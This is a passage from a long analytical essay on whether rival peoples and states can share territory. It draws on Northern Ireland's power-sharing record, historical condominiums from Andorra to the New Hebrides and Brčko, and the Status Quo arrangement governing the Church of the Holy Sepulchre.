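Northern Ireland was created by the partition of Ireland in 1921, which followed the hardening of positions that Goddard describes and left a large Catholic minority in the north. The Troubles began there in the late 1960s and had killed about 3,500 people by 1998. Sambanis's data start after the Second World War, so they include the Troubles but not the partition.

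The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 uses most of Lijphart's devices. The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers, and if one resigns the other loses office too. Parties receive most ministries in proportion to their seats. Key votes need support from both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The agreement does not permanently settle Northern Ireland's status, since a majority of its voters could still choose unity.

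Ministers took office in December 1999. The government then stopped for long periods four times:

| Stoppage | Immediate cause |
|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | The Irish Republican Army (IRA), the main nationalist armed group, had not begun to disarm |
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Allegations of an IRA spy ring inside the government |
| January 2017 to January 2020 | The deputy First Minister, from the nationalist party Sinn Féin, resigned over a mismanaged heating subsidy |
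| February 2022 to February 2024 | The First Minister, from the Democratic Unionist Party, resigned over trade checks introduced after Brexit |

The stoppages add up to about ten of the 24 years to February 2024. That is a poor record for running hospitals and schools, but none of the stoppages led back to war. The IRA declared its campaign over in July 2005 and finished disarming that September, in the middle of the longest stoppage.

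When a party walks out of the power-sharing government in Belfast, British ministers or local civil servants take over the departments, and the police carry on working. The party can therefore leave over a grievance without exposing its supporters to attack, and return when it has won something. Chapman and Roeder expect autonomy to give leaders more ways to escalate. It did in Northern Ireland, where leaders escalated by resigning from government.

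The cost of deterrence in Northern Ireland also changed over time, whereas the example fixes the cost of armies at 0.15. Britain had more than 20,000 soldiers there in 1972, and the army stopped supporting the police in 2007. Some separation remains, including walls between Catholic and Protestant streets in Belfast.

The case has limits as a model, because Britain and Ireland both backed the agreement and a rich state was ready to govern whenever the parties would not. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl find that higher income and faster growth after a war make renewed war less likely, and Northern Ireland had an advantage there over most countries in their data. The case still refutes the strong claim that peoples who have fought an ethnic war cannot live under shared institutions until someone moves them apart.

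The datasets capture almost none of this. Sambanis dates the end of the war to 1994, as do Chapman and Roeder, so their two-year tests finish before the agreement. Chapman and Roeder classify the outcome as autonomy, but London governed the region directly until December 1999. Sambanis records two years without residual violence, but an IRA bomb killed two people in London's Docklands in February 1996.

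### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Unrecognized states can help distinguish Kaufmann's early view from Chapman and Roeder's. If peace depends on where people live, a complete separation should hold without recognition. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-held region of Azerbaijan, had almost no Azerbaijanis left after the war of the early 1990s, and a ceasefire lasted there in some form from 1994. Azerbaijan then won back much of the lost territory in 2020 and took the rest in September 2023, when more than 100,000 Armenians fled. Separation without sovereignty failed, but Azerbaijan had also grown much stronger over a quarter of a century. Powell's account of shifting power would also predict this outcome, so this case alone cannot show that recognition would have saved the arrangement.

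A larger comparison would need records that barely exist. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl ask for village-level data on where each group lived before and after every civil war. Researchers would also have to agree on the list of partitions before looking at outcomes, count negotiated power-sharing separately from military victory, and follow each case for decades on both sides of any new border.

Even then they would need a cause of partition that has no other influence on later peace, and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl doubt that anyone will find one. Research on power-sharing has come closer. In *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022), Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig use differences between British and French colonial rule that affected which ethnic groups held office after independence. They find that including groups in government lowers the risk of civil war. This supports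 Lijphart more than Kaufmann, but it concerns civil war in general, while Kaufmann's claim is about peoples who have already fought one.

Even perfect data would not resolve all of the disagreement, because separating mixed populations usually means driving people from their homes. If a study measures only whether fighting resumes, a thorough expulsion that prevents further fighting counts as a success.

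## Does joint rule of a territory last? Andorra, Pheasant Island, Schleswig-Holstein and the New Hebrides

In a condominium, the claimants share sovereignty over a territory, so they do not have to divide it or force anyone to leave. But governments that could not agree on who should have the territory must then agree on its police, courts, taxes and roads for as long as the arrangement lasts.

Many lawyers doubt that joint rule can last. Samuels quotes an encyclopedia of international law that dismisses the condominium as never more than "an emergency or temporary solution or a measure of last resort". He disagrees, arguing that condominiums failed because statesmen improvised them in a crisis, meant them to be short or let one partner dominate, and that a well-designed one could last.

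His design borrows from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied villagers in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines who had long shared pastures, forests or irrigation canals. Samuels uses her principles of clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, monitoring, graduated penalties, a way of settling disputes and several layers of government. He adds equal partners, detailed rules on matters such as citizenship and courts, and outsiders who give both sides a reason to stay in, all drawn from past condominiums.

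The list is sensible, but the evidence behind it is thin. The village schemes Samuels relies on had all survived, so they cannot show whether failed schemes lacked the same features. He also says that a thirteenth-century BC treaty between Egypt and the Hittites let each partner supervise the other, but admits in a note that the arrangement's precise features are unknown.

### Andorra since 1278

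The bishops of Urgell and the family of the counts of Foix fought for nearly a century over Andorra and the country around it. According to *Els senyors d'Andorra, els coprínceps*, a short history from the Consell General, Andorra's parliament, the king of Aragon pressed them to settle because he wanted no more rebellions in his realm. The result was the *pariatge* of 8 September 1278, which bound both lords and their successors. In a lecture reported in Alto's *Historian* (2025), the historian Albert Villaró stresses that it was an arbitral ruling rather than a treaty.

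*Cosenyoriu asimètric* (Gascón i Chopo, 2019) sets out its terms for Andorra, which were short. The Andorrans paid their main tax to the bishop one year and to the count the next. Each lord had a bailiff in the valleys, and the two bailiffs judged cases together, but either could act alone if the other was away. Both lords could call up Andorran men to fight, though never against each other. In 1288 they also agreed that neither would build fortresses in Andorra and that they would appoint its notaries jointly.

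The military rules removed an obvious reason to cheat. Without fortresses or the right to use Andorran soldiers against the other, neither lord could gain much advantage from the valleys.

The count had the larger share. The bishop could collect no more than 4,000 *sous* in his tax year, while the count could collect any amount in his, and the count also took more of the proceeds of justice. In return, the count was supposed to swear homage to the bishop as his vassal, but this ceremony soon fell out of use.

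That neglected ceremony may have saved the arrangement. In 1512 Ferdinand of Aragon conquered Navarre, whose rulers had inherited the county of Foix, and confiscated their lands south of the Pyrenees. He granted Andorra to his wife, Germaine de Foix, in January 1513. According to an eighteenth-century church history cited by Gascón, she never took possession because she would have had to swear homage to a bishop who was himself the crown's vassal. This account comes from the bishop's side and was written 250 years later, so it deserves some suspicion. But the queen of Navarre kept collecting Andorra's tax in 1513 and 1515, and every territory Germaine did take over now belongs to Spain.

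In an earlier crisis, in 1396, the count of Foix claimed the crown of Aragon and invaded Catalonia through Andorra. The king of Aragon confiscated the count's half of Andorra, then returned it to the count's heirs in 1400 on the terms of the *pariatge*.

Villaró argues that Andorra survived because its two lords were roughly equal in power, and that if either had been much stronger, he would have taken over the valleys. What happened in Organyà, a nearby town under a similar agreement, supports this view. A member of the Aragonese royal family took the count's place there, and the crown ended up with the town.

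Equality between the two lords explains Andorra's medieval centuries better than its later ones. In 1589 the count's heir became Henry IV of France, so one of the most powerful kings in Europe now shared Andorra with a bishop. Spain probably protected the bishop's share because it did not want France on its side of the mountains, although the bishop's rights never passed to the Spanish state. Revolutionary France gave up its share as a feudal relic in 1793, but Andorra survived the withdrawal, and Napoleon took the share up again in 1806.

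Inequality can also preserve a joint title in name only. From 1899 to 1956 the British and Egyptian flags both flew over Sudan, but the governors were British, and Britain had told Egypt that it expected Egypt to follow its advice. For a long time Egypt was too weak to object. Samuels is right that this was hardly joint rule, yet it lasted longer than many arrangements between equals.

Andorra adopted its present constitution in 1993. The text, in Constitute Project's *Andorra 1993* (1993), makes the two princes, the bishop and the president of France, "jointly and indivisibly" head of state, with equal powers and equal budgets. An elected government runs the country, and most of the princes' acts need the countersignature of an Andorran official. Each prince has from the eighth to the fifteenth day after receiving a law to sign it, and either can first send it to the constitutional court.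 One prince's signature is enough if the court approves the law or if something prevents the other from signing in time. The princes have more power over some treaties with France and Spain, on matters such as security and territory. Each appoints one of the negotiators, and the text needs their consent.

These rules make it hard for one prince to block the state, but he can still give up his position. Andorran politicians have long worried that legalizing abortion would end the co-principality, because a Catholic bishop might refuse to remain head of a state that allowed it.

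Both princes were active in 2026. VilaWeb's *El Copríncep Macron nomena Frédéric Rose representant personal a Andorra* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron appointed a new personal representative. In November the bishop, Josep-Lluís Serrano, received the diplomats accredited to Andorra and argued for closer ties with the European Union, according to Altaveu's *El copríncep episcopal defensa l'acostament a la UE per diversificar l'economia andorrana*.

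### Moresnet, Pheasant Island and early medieval Cyprus

The Congress of Vienna drew the border between Prussia and the Netherlands so vaguely that both could claim Moresnet, a district near Aachen with a valuable zinc mine. In 1816 they took one village each and shared the mine and the neighboring village of Kelmis. Belgium took over the Dutch share after breaking away from the Netherlands in 1830.

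Two commissioners, one from each state, governed the shared territory, which later gained a mayor and a council. The French law codes from Napoleon's empire stayed in force. Neither government could change them without the other's consent, so a disagreement left the old law in place rather than no law. As a result, people in Kelmis were still living under these codes in the twentieth century.

The treaty and later practice dealt with most of the questions that might have caused trouble:

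- Miners who moved in kept their own nationality and remained subject to their own country's criminal law.
- The original inhabitants, fewer than 500 people, were joint citizens of both states but owed military service to neither.
- The parties to a civil case could go to a court in Belgium or one in Prussia.
- From 1853 each commissioner could call in police from his own country.

Residents also paid low taxes and no duty on imports from either neighbour. Around 1900, after the zinc had run out, Prussia began to press its claim harder, and critics accused it of obstructing the administration to force a decision. Joint rule had lasted peacefully for 98 years when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, in a war that was not about Moresnet. Germany annexed the territory the next year, and the Treaty of Versailles gave it to Belgium in 1919.

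The same 1816 treaty made the streams along the border common property. More than a century later, a miller on the German side tried to register his right to draw water from one of them. The authorities refused, and a German court held that neither state could legislate for the stream on its own. Samuels reasonably finds this encouraging, because the court enforced the treaty even though doing so limited its own country's freedom to act. But Germany had little to gain from breaking the treaty over a water mill.

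Pheasant Island needs even less administration. Its joint rule began in law almost two centuries after France and Spain made peace there in 1659, the date many accounts give for its start. The two states take turns governing the island, Spain for 181 days in an ordinary year and France for 184. Nobody lives there, so there are no voters, schools or taxes to argue about, and neither state can do anything there in its six months that would hurt the other.

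Cyprus was much more valuable. In 688 the Byzantine emperor Justinian II and the caliph Abd al-Malik agreed to divide its taxes equally. The arrangement lasted, with interruptions, until Byzantium reconquered the island in 965, although the two empires were at war on the mainland for much of that time. An Arab fleet also raided Cyprus itself in 806.

Money is easy to divide, and the emperor and the caliph could split the taxes from Cyprus without having their officials sit on a joint council. Each empire also kept the other from using the island freely as a naval base. Records are sparse, and it is unclear how far either governed Cyprus from day to day. Still, the two were plainly not on good terms, which critics argue states must be before they can share a territory.

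### Schleswig-Holstein: one title, two administrations

Austria and Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and became joint owners of three duchies, Schleswig, Holstein and Lauenburg. Under the Convention of Gastein of 14 August 1865, they kept joint title to Schleswig and Holstein but divided the administration, with Austria governing Holstein and Prussia governing Schleswig. Prussia took Lauenburg outright. Within a year the two were at war, and in August 1866 a defeated Austria gave Prussia all its rights in the duchies.

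Samuels finds much to admire in this arrangement. He argues that because each state still held title to the whole, neither could easily breach the spirit of the agreement. He also thinks that a shared conservative ideology, which he associates with the Austrian statesman Metternich, helped the partners deal with new political movements in the duchies. Yet in a later note he describes it as a placeholder that lasted until Prussia was strong enough to take everything.

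The note is closer to the truth. Metternich had fallen from power in 1848. Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia's government in 1865, was also a conservative and shared Austria's belief in monarchy, but this did not stop him from seeking to remove Austria from German affairs.

The joint title did not restrain Prussia either, and even gave it a pretext. In June 1866 Austria asked the German Confederation, the league of German states, to decide the duchies' future, and summoned Holstein's assembly. Prussia protested that Austria could not do this alone because the two states owned Holstein together, and it sent in troops. If Austria had owned Holstein outright, Bismarck would probably have found another excuse.

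Separate administration also left each partner with its own soldiers in its own duchy. Holstein lay between Schleswig and the rest of Germany, so Prussia had to secure military roads through Austrian-run territory. The arrangement had none of the safeguards in the Andorran agreements. But the partners were fighting over who would lead Germany, and rules for governing two duchies probably could not have settled that. The case is better evidence for Powell's argument about shifting power than for the claim that condominiums fail by nature.

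### Two Pacific experiments

In 1889 Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to supervise Samoa together. The islands were to stay independent and neutral, and none of the three powers could exercise separate control. Samuels calls this a false condominium, because the three did not hold sovereignty. He still suggests, based on its arbitral tribunal, that three partners can avoid deadlock because two can outvote the third. In his account, the tribunal had a member from each power and decided by majority vote.

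Britain, Germany and the United States were ruling Samoa jointly when a dispute over the kingship turned violent in 1899. Britain and the United States backed one claimant, and their warships shelled the followers of his rival, to whom Germany was more sympathetic. Two of the powers had in effect overruled the third, and by the end of the year all three had given up on joint rule.

Joint rule of Samoa ended in partition and compensation, without a war between the three powers. Under the agreements of 1899, Germany took the larger western islands, now the independent state of Samoa, and the United States took the eastern ones, now American Samoa. Britain gave up its claims in return for concessions elsewhere, including Tonga. Samuels wrongly writes that the agreements gave the United States control over the islands.

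The New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, lasted much longer. British and French settlers both lived in the islands by the late nineteenth century, and from 1887 a joint naval commission protected them. In 1906 the two governments established a condominium, partly to keep any third power out. Its institutions came in pairs:

| Function | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Executive | A British and a French resident commissioner, who had to act together on major decisions |
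| Jurisdiction | Each state over its own nationals, both together over islanders |
| Courts | A Joint Court with a British judge, a French judge and a neutral third member |
| Police | Two forces, each under its own commandant |
| Money | Two official currencies, with joint services paid for from local revenue and equal contributions |

The New Hebrides probably came closer to Samuels's model than any other colonial condominium. It had equal partners, written rules and a neutral judge, and it kept Britain and France from quarrelling seriously over the islands for 74 years. Samuels praises its longevity and says it incorporated local traditions effectively.

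The islanders had less reason to praise the New Hebrides condominium, which English speakers there nicknamed "the pandemonium". They could not become British or French by living there, and the condominium gave them no nationality of its own, so they were effectively stateless in their own country. The Joint Court registered settlers' claims to land that islanders often said they had never sold. Voters did not elect a representative assembly until 1975. British and French schools taught separate groups of children in different languages, and this division carried over into party politics.

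The need for Britain and France to agree did the most damage at the end of their joint rule. In 1980 a movement on the island of Espiritu Santo, supported by some French settlers, tried to secede before the New Hebrides became independent. Britain and France disagreed about using force, and the troops they eventually landed did not disarm the rebels. The territory became independent as Vanuatu on 30 July and asked Papua New Guinea for help, and Papua New Guinean soldiers put down the revolt within weeks. The new constitution returned all land to its customary owners.

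The New Hebrides suggests that a settlement can last without serving the local population. Its paired institutions protected Britain and France from each other, but islanders suffered from the duplication and delay. Samuels is more optimistic. He concedes that negotiators care more about their own interests than about the local population, but thinks a durable settlement serves both. Inhabitants today are also more likely to have a say. When Britain explored sharing sovereignty over Gibraltar with Spain, Gibraltarians held a referendum in 2002 and almost 99 per cent voted against the idea.

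### Brčko, a condominium made by arbitrators

Brčko is a town in northern Bosnia, on the narrow corridor that joins the two halves of Republika Srpska, the country's Serb-run region. The town also gives the Federation, the region run mainly by Bosniaks and Croats, access to the Sava river. Neither side would give up Brčko at the Dayton peace talks in 1995, and the dispute nearly wrecked the agreement, so the negotiators left the question to arbitration.

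The arbitrators' final award of 1999 made the district a condominium of the two regions. Samuels describes the dispute as one between Serbia and Bosnia, which is misleading because both regions are parts of Bosnia. The two regions own the territory jointly, but the award gave their powers there to a single district government with its own multi-ethnic police. It also removed both regions' armies from the district.

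The award also included a penalty. If either region seriously obstructed the settlement, the tribunal could take the district away from it and give it to the other. This addresses the commitment problem unusually directly, because a side that cheats risks losing the district it hoped to gain. An international supervisor who could overrule local officials monitored the settlement, and foreign troops were nearby.

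The Brčko district began in March 2000, and Bosnia wrote its status into the constitution in 2009. The supervisor suspended his work in 2012, but the tribunal kept its authority. In 2026 the district still belongs to both regions, and its population is usually given as about 83,500. Joint ownership has survived in a strategically vital place where people had recently killed each other. It is harder to say how much the condominium contributed to this, since the two regions have so little part in governing the district.

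### Do frontier condominiums die younger?

Samuels distinguishes frontier condominiums, which border all their owners, from colonial ones, which border none. He says that frontier condominiums have generally been shorter-lived, because neighbours have to deal with border crossings, currency, citizenship and voting. His own land cases do not bear this out:

| Territory | Type | Years shared | How it ended |
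|---|---|---|---|
| Moresnet | Frontier | 103 (1816–1919) | German invasion, then award to Belgium |
| Sakhalin (Russia and Japan) | Frontier | 20 (1855–75) | Japan gave up its share for the Kuril Islands |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Mixed | 2 (1864–66) | War between the owners |
| New Hebrides | Colonial | 74 (1906–80) | Independence |
| Canton and Enderbury (Britain and the United States) | Colonial | 40 (1939–79) | Independence as part of Kiribati |
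| Samoa | Colonial | 10 (1889–99) | Division |

If Schleswig-Holstein counts as a frontier case, frontier condominiums lasted about 42 years on average and colonial ones about 41. Samuels himself classifies Schleswig-Holstein as a hybrid and Samoa as a false condominium. Without those two, the averages rise to 62 years for frontier condominiums and 57 for colonial ones. Each group has only two or three cases, so neither comparison means much.

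In one note, Samuels cites Andorra as an excellent example of why frontier condominiums are short-lived, although its lords had shared it for 715 years by the time of the 1993 constitution. A few notes later he says that it was not strictly a condominium, because one of the owners was a bishop and not a state. That is a fair legal point, but it means Andorra cannot be an example of a frontier condominium. Pheasant Island, which certainly lies on a frontier, has been under joint rule for 170 years.

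How an arrangement ended matters more than how long it lasted. Independence movements ended the New Hebrides and the Canton and Enderbury condominiums, and would have done so however well the owners got on. No such movement threatened Moresnet. Of the six arrangements, only Schleswig-Holstein's ended because the owners went to war over the territory, and that war was mostly about something else.

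### How much the size of the stake explains

A simpler explanation for why some joint arrangements lasted is that nobody cared enough to end them. Pheasant Island fits this explanation well. So do Canton and Enderbury, two atolls that interested the United States as landing strips and Britain for their phosphate. The two governments set aside their competing claims for fifty years and let an American company build an airport that British aircraft could also use for a fee.

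But a small stake better explains why owners did not fight over a territory than why they kept sharing it, since one owner can sell a place that matters little. Lübeck sold its share of Bergedorf, a town near Hamburg, to its partner in 1868 after more than four centuries of joint rule. Japan traded away its share of Sakhalin. Canada and Denmark considered a condominium for Hans Island, a barren Arctic rock, but in 2022 split it down the middle instead. This is what Lauterpacht expected of friendly states.

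Two of the failures also fit badly with the idea that joint rule lasts when a territory is worth little. Moresnet should have become safer once the zinc was gone, but Prussia then grew more aggressive. Samoa was of minor value to three great powers, yet they could not share it for more than ten years.

The main evidence against the view that joint rule lasts only where little is at stake comes from valuable places that stayed shared. Samuels relies on the Gulf of Fonseca. When Nicaragua granted the United States a naval base there in 1914, El Salvador sued, and a Central American court ruled in 1917 that one co-owner could not let an outsider in without the others' consent. The International Court of Justice later built on that decision. The gulf is a useful precedent, but its owners did not choose to share it, nobody lives on the water, and their patrols have continued to clash over fishing.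 Brčko and Cyprus are stronger cases, because both were strategically important and had owners with strong reasons to distrust each other. Brčko had foreign soldiers to enforce its settlement. Cyprus had no authority above the two empires that shared it, though far less is known about how that arrangement worked.

Samuels partly accepts the low-stakes view when he decides where to try his model. He chooses the Kuril Islands, which Russia holds and Japan partly claims, over Jerusalem and Kashmir because the population is small and passions are lower. The model's prospects are poor even there, since Russia's constitution has barred it from giving up territory since 2020 and Moscow broke off peace-treaty talks with Japan in 2022.

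Whether joint rule lasts may depend more on a territory's military use than on its value. Andorra's lords could not fortify it, Brčko has no army in it, and neither of the empires that shared Cyprus could freely use it against the other. In Schleswig-Holstein, by contrast, each owner had troops in place and a reason to want the other's half. The pattern comes from a handful of cases and could easily be a coincidence, but it fits Powell's theory, in which a promise to share is easiest to keep when possession does not make the holder stronger.

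## Who keeps the peace in a shared church? The Status Quo at the Holy Sepulchre

Six Christian communities share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, where most Christians believe that Jesus was buried and rose from the dead. Possessing part of the building strengthens a community's legal claim to it, so a community that mends a roof or sweeps a step gains evidence of ownership that it can use in the next quarrel. On Powell's reasoning, this should make the church hard to share.

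The Christian communities that share the Holy Sepulchre have never had to keep the peace alone. Ottoman, British, Jordanian and Israeli governments have each in turn had final authority over their disputes. The church therefore shows what rival owners can manage among themselves and what they need an outsider for. Its rules are called the Status Quo, a phrase also used for a different arrangement at the nearby Temple Mount.

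### A freeze that suited one side

Before shares of the church were frozen, each community's share changed with its numbers, its money and the sultan's favour. First place passed between the Greek Orthodox and the Roman Catholics six times between 1630 and 1637, according to the preface to Cust's *The Status Quo in the Holy Places* (1929), a handbook for British officials in Palestine. The Orthodox regained it in 1757. Many accounts trace the Status Quo to a decree of that year, though Parallel Histories, in *The Status Quo*, writes only that the sultan "is supposed to have decreed" it.

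After a fire in 1808, the Orthodox rebuilt much of the church with Russian support and removed the tombs of the crusader kings. Cust repeats a report that they paid two and a half million roubles for permission and one and a half million for the work. If the Ottoman government could charge this much for permission, it had little reason to end the rivalry.

In 1850 France and four other Catholic states demanded the places that Catholics had held before 1757. Russia, which claimed to protect the Ottoman Empire's Orthodox Christians, threatened to withdraw its ambassador if the sultan agreed. Sultan Abdulmejid appointed a commission, and in February 1852 he sent his decision to the governor and judge of Jerusalem.

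The English text in Palquest's *Imperial Firman Concerning the Christian Holy Places* names the disputed places, including the great dome, the smaller one over Christ's tomb, and Golgotha, the site of the crucifixion. The sultan ruled that the Catholics had no right to exclusive possession of any of them, and that all "must be left in their present state". This was largely a victory for the Orthodox, because the existing arrangement favoured them. The Catholics kept their right to worship at the Tomb of the Virgin Mary, outside the city walls.

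Athanasius Macora, a Franciscan friar who has dealt with the Status Quo for more than 25 years, explains in CNA's *What is the 'Status Quo' that governs some of Jerusalem's holiest sites?* (2024) that the decree is an order against change, which people mistake for a rule book. He compares it to a ceasefire. Custom and later rulings, not the decree, settle details such as who sweeps which step.

### From a door key to the Crimean War

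Abdulmejid had also made promises to France. In December 1852, under French pressure, his officials gave the Catholics a key to the main door of the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem. Russia mobilized troops and sent Prince Alexander Menshikov to Constantinople. By May 1853 he had settled the quarrel over the holy places with the French and the Ottomans. But he also demanded a formal Russian right to protect the sultan's millions of Orthodox subjects, and the Ottomans refused. Russia occupied the Danubian principalities in July, the Ottomans declared war in October, and Britain and France joined them the following March.

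*British and Israeli Maintenance of the Status Quo in the Holy Places* (2003) describes the 1852 decree as "a futile attempt to avoid a war". The decree did fail to prevent war, but the powers fought over influence in the Ottoman Empire, after they had agreed about the churches.

The peace treaty left the Status Quo in place. In the Treaty of Berlin of 1878, the powers barred any change to it without their general consent, so a sultan could no longer sell precedence in the church to a higher bidder without breaking a treaty.

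### Who holds what

Three communities own most of the church, and the others have little more than a right to worship. This is how Cust described their positions in 1929:

| Community | Main holdings | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Greek Orthodox | The central choir, the northern half of Calvary and several chapels | Must notify the other two major communities of important changes |
| Roman Catholics | The southern half of Calvary, the Chapel of the Apparition and part of the galleries | Only Franciscans may hold services independently |
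| Armenians | The Chapel of St Helena and part of the galleries | The other two dispute their sole right to repair the chapel |
| Copts | A small chapel built against the back of the tomb in 1573 | No residence and no daily services |
| Syrian Orthodox | None undisputed | Worship in a chapel that the Armenians say is theirs |
| Ethiopians | None inside | Live on the roof and hold Easter services there |

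The three major communities jointly own the entrance, the great dome, the floor beneath it and the Edicule (the shrine around the tomb). They split the cost of repairs to these equally and take weekly turns sweeping the floor. Forty-three lamps hang over the tomb, thirteen for each of the three communities and four for the Copts.

The Orthodox have the right to celebrate first each night, and the heads of the resident clergy agree on the other hours. In *An AP reporter spends the night locked inside Jerusalem's holiest church*, Dell'Orto (2026) describes watching Orthodox, Catholic and Armenian priests begin their services in rotation around midnight. The prayers usually end at about six. The church's clocks do not change for summer time, so for part of the year the timetable differs from city time by an hour.

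Two Muslim families look after the church door. The Joudeh family holds the key and the Nuseibeh family opens the door. When a community wants to go in or out, it knocks at a small hatch, an Orthodox servant fetches the doorkeepers, and someone passes a ladder out through the hatch so that the doorkeepers can reach the upper bolt. In Easter week each major community has its own day to have the door opened. Cust had heard of no quarrels over opening or closing this door, though his handbook records many over latches, doorsteps and the right to dust a door.

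### Fighting for the right to pay

The churches that share the Holy Sepulchre compete to pay for repairs, because permission to repair a roof or floor, or to hang a lamp or picture on a pillar, implies exclusive possession of that part of the building. According to Prospect's *The curious case of the ladder* (2022), they fear that if a rival sweeps a corner once, they will have no good argument for stopping him the next time, and the corner will eventually become his.

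Where two communities claim the same part of the church, neither may repair it. The government does any urgent work without settling who should pay. Officials can also arrange a trade. After an earthquake in 1927, the Orthodox wanted to pay the full cost of repairing the dome over their choir, while the Catholics and Armenians wanted to pay a share. The British proposed that the Orthodox pay for the dome, the Armenians restore the Chapel of St Helena, and the Catholics put in an iron staircase.

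A community that rejects a government ruling can lodge a formal protest, and officials then record that the Status Quo has not changed. This lets the community tolerate the ruling without giving up its claim.

Without such a device, small acts can turn violent. In 1901 Catholic and Orthodox monks had a bloody fight over who should clean the lowest step of a staircase, which belonged to the Catholics but barely rose above a courtyard that the Orthodox swept. The solution was for both to sweep it, the Catholics every day at dawn and the Orthodox sometimes, when they did the courtyard.

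In November 2008 Armenian and Greek monks fought beside the Edicule. The Greeks wanted one of their own monks inside it during an Armenian procession, fearing that his absence would weaken their claim to the tomb. The Armenians refused, and the Greeks blocked the procession. Israeli riot police broke up the fight and arrested a monk from each side.

The ladder on the ledge above the entrance is a gentler result of the same rules. It appears in an engraving of 1728, and nobody knows for certain why it is there. A tourist hid it in 1997 and someone moved it along the ledge in 2009, but it was put back both times. Prospect says that it can never be moved. Macora explains more precisely that the ladder belongs to the Armenians and could be removed if the three major communities agreed. It has presumably stayed because nobody would gain enough from removing it to justify the negotiation.

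### The monastery on the roof

Deir es-Sultan is a cluster of small rooms and two chapels on the church's roof, where Ethiopian monks live. The Copts say they own it and took the Ethiopians in as guests. The Ethiopians say it has been theirs since the seventeenth century, when they could no longer afford Ottoman dues and lost their places inside.

In 1838 a plague killed the Ethiopian monks. The Copts got permission to burn the monks' library, including any title deeds, on the grounds that it was infected, and took the keys. The Ethiopians later recovered the keys, but in 1863 an Ottoman inquiry found in the Copts' favour and officials had new locks made. After a quarrel in 1889, the Copts shut the Ethiopians out of a chapel. Ottoman officials did not make the Copts reopen it, but they let the Ethiopians put up a tent on the terrace for Easter.

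Later rulers were no more successful. In 1961 Jordan awarded the monastery to the Ethiopians, then reversed its decision within weeks, after Egypt objected. At Easter 1970, while the Copts were praying in the church below, the Ethiopians changed the locks, and Israeli police kept the Copts from returning. In 1971 Israel's Supreme Court ordered the government to give back the keys, but allowed it to decide first who owned the monastery. The government has never decided. Watani, an Egyptian Coptic newspaper, treats the ruling as a clear Coptic victory that Israel has ignored.

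The Copts and the Ethiopians have each kept a monk on the roof to guard their claim. On a hot day in July 2002, the Coptic monk moved his chair into the shade. The Ethiopians took this as an encroachment, and the fight that followed sent eleven people to hospital. In 2018, police dragged away Coptic monks who were blocking repairs.

A Coptic official told The Media Line that the dispute was "a political game" between the Israeli and Ethiopian governments. He was hardly impartial, but a remark by the Israeli politician Tsega Melaku gives his claim some support. She told Ethiopian journalists that she and others had "done our utmost" for the Ethiopian church, according to Capital Ethiopia. Because the Status Quo protects whoever is in possession, a government that lets one side change the locks is in effect deciding ownership.

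### What it took to mend the tomb

The 1927 earthquake left the whole church unsafe. In 1938 the British closed it to pilgrims in Holy Week to force an agreement on repairs. Services continued in private, but The Times noted that losing pilgrims and visitors would cut an important source of the communities' income. The communities agreed to divide the costs equally, but the Orthodox then withdrew, fearing that equal payment would weaken their claims. British engineers propped up the building anyway, and in 1947 they put an iron cage around the Edicule.

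The communities agreed on a general restoration in 1959, under Jordanian rule, but the cage stayed in place for seventy years in all. In February 2015 Israeli police shut the shrine for a few hours because officials considered it unsafe. The three major communities agreed on repairs the following year, and a team from the National Technical University of Athens finished them in March 2017.

The closure probably helped to break the deadlock, because it threatened all three owners at once and gave none of them a new claim. But the British had tried something similar in 1938 without lasting success, so the closure cannot be the whole explanation. Money also helped, and foreign donors could provide it without acquiring a claim to what they paid to repair. The work cost more than $3 million. The three communities and King Abdullah II of Jordan contributed, and the philanthropist Mica Ertegun gave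 more than $1 million through the World Monuments Fund.

The Orthodox directed the repair of the tomb. According to Trenton Monitor's *Franciscan custos hopes Holy Sepulcher cooperation can serve as example*, the three communities put the Franciscans in charge of the next project, the church floor. Church Times had earlier described a plan for two Italian institutions to do the work under a joint committee of the three communities, with money from King Abdullah and reportedly the Vatican. Workers lifted the first slab in March 2022. Aleteia (2025) expected them to finish replacing the floor, which covers more than 10,700 square feet, by early 2026.

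*Doors at the entrance of the Church of the Holy Sepulchre removed* (Cardiel, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the communities also agreed to have the great wooden doors taken down for restoration. By August the doors were closing again each night, while work on the building continued.

### A keeper with interests of its own

Unlike the government, the Muslim doorkeepers keep the peace without any power to punish. They hold a key that none of the communities could hold without alarming the others, and this seems to have been enough to prevent disputes over the door.

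The government can force people to obey. According to the Manawatu Times' *Clash of Religions in Holy City* (1929), the British governor averted a serious fight that year by making the Catholics wait at an altar until the Greeks had finished with their incense. Two years later, according to JTA's *Maintaining Status Quo in Palestine* (1931), the governor even stopped the Archbishop of Canterbury from replying to a speech of welcome in the church. Britain had no church of its own to advance there, or at least took care to appear that way. It was less careful with weaker communities. In 1939, after the Copts refused to let a British works clerk measure their part of the roof, engineers went in with a police escort.

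In the Catholic leaders' view, Israeli police themselves caused the most serious recent breach of the Status Quo. On Palm Sunday, 29 March 2026, during the war with Iran, they stopped Cardinal Pierbattista Pizzaballa and the head of the Franciscans in the Holy Land on their way to celebrate Mass. In their *Joint Press Release* (2026), the Latin Patriarchate of Jerusalem and the Custody of the Holy Land called this an extreme departure from respect for the Status Quo and said it had not happened for centuries. The police replied that they had closed the holy sites of all religions in the Old City, where large rescue vehicles could not get through.

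France and Italy protested, and the United States expressed concern. Just after midnight, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced he had ordered access for the cardinal, according to SBS's *Outcry as Israel blocks cardinal from Jerusalem's Holy Sepulchre on Palm Sunday*. A few days later the Patriarchate said the matter had been resolved. As in 1850, the Catholics had foreign governments to speak for them, which the Syrian Orthodox could not count on.

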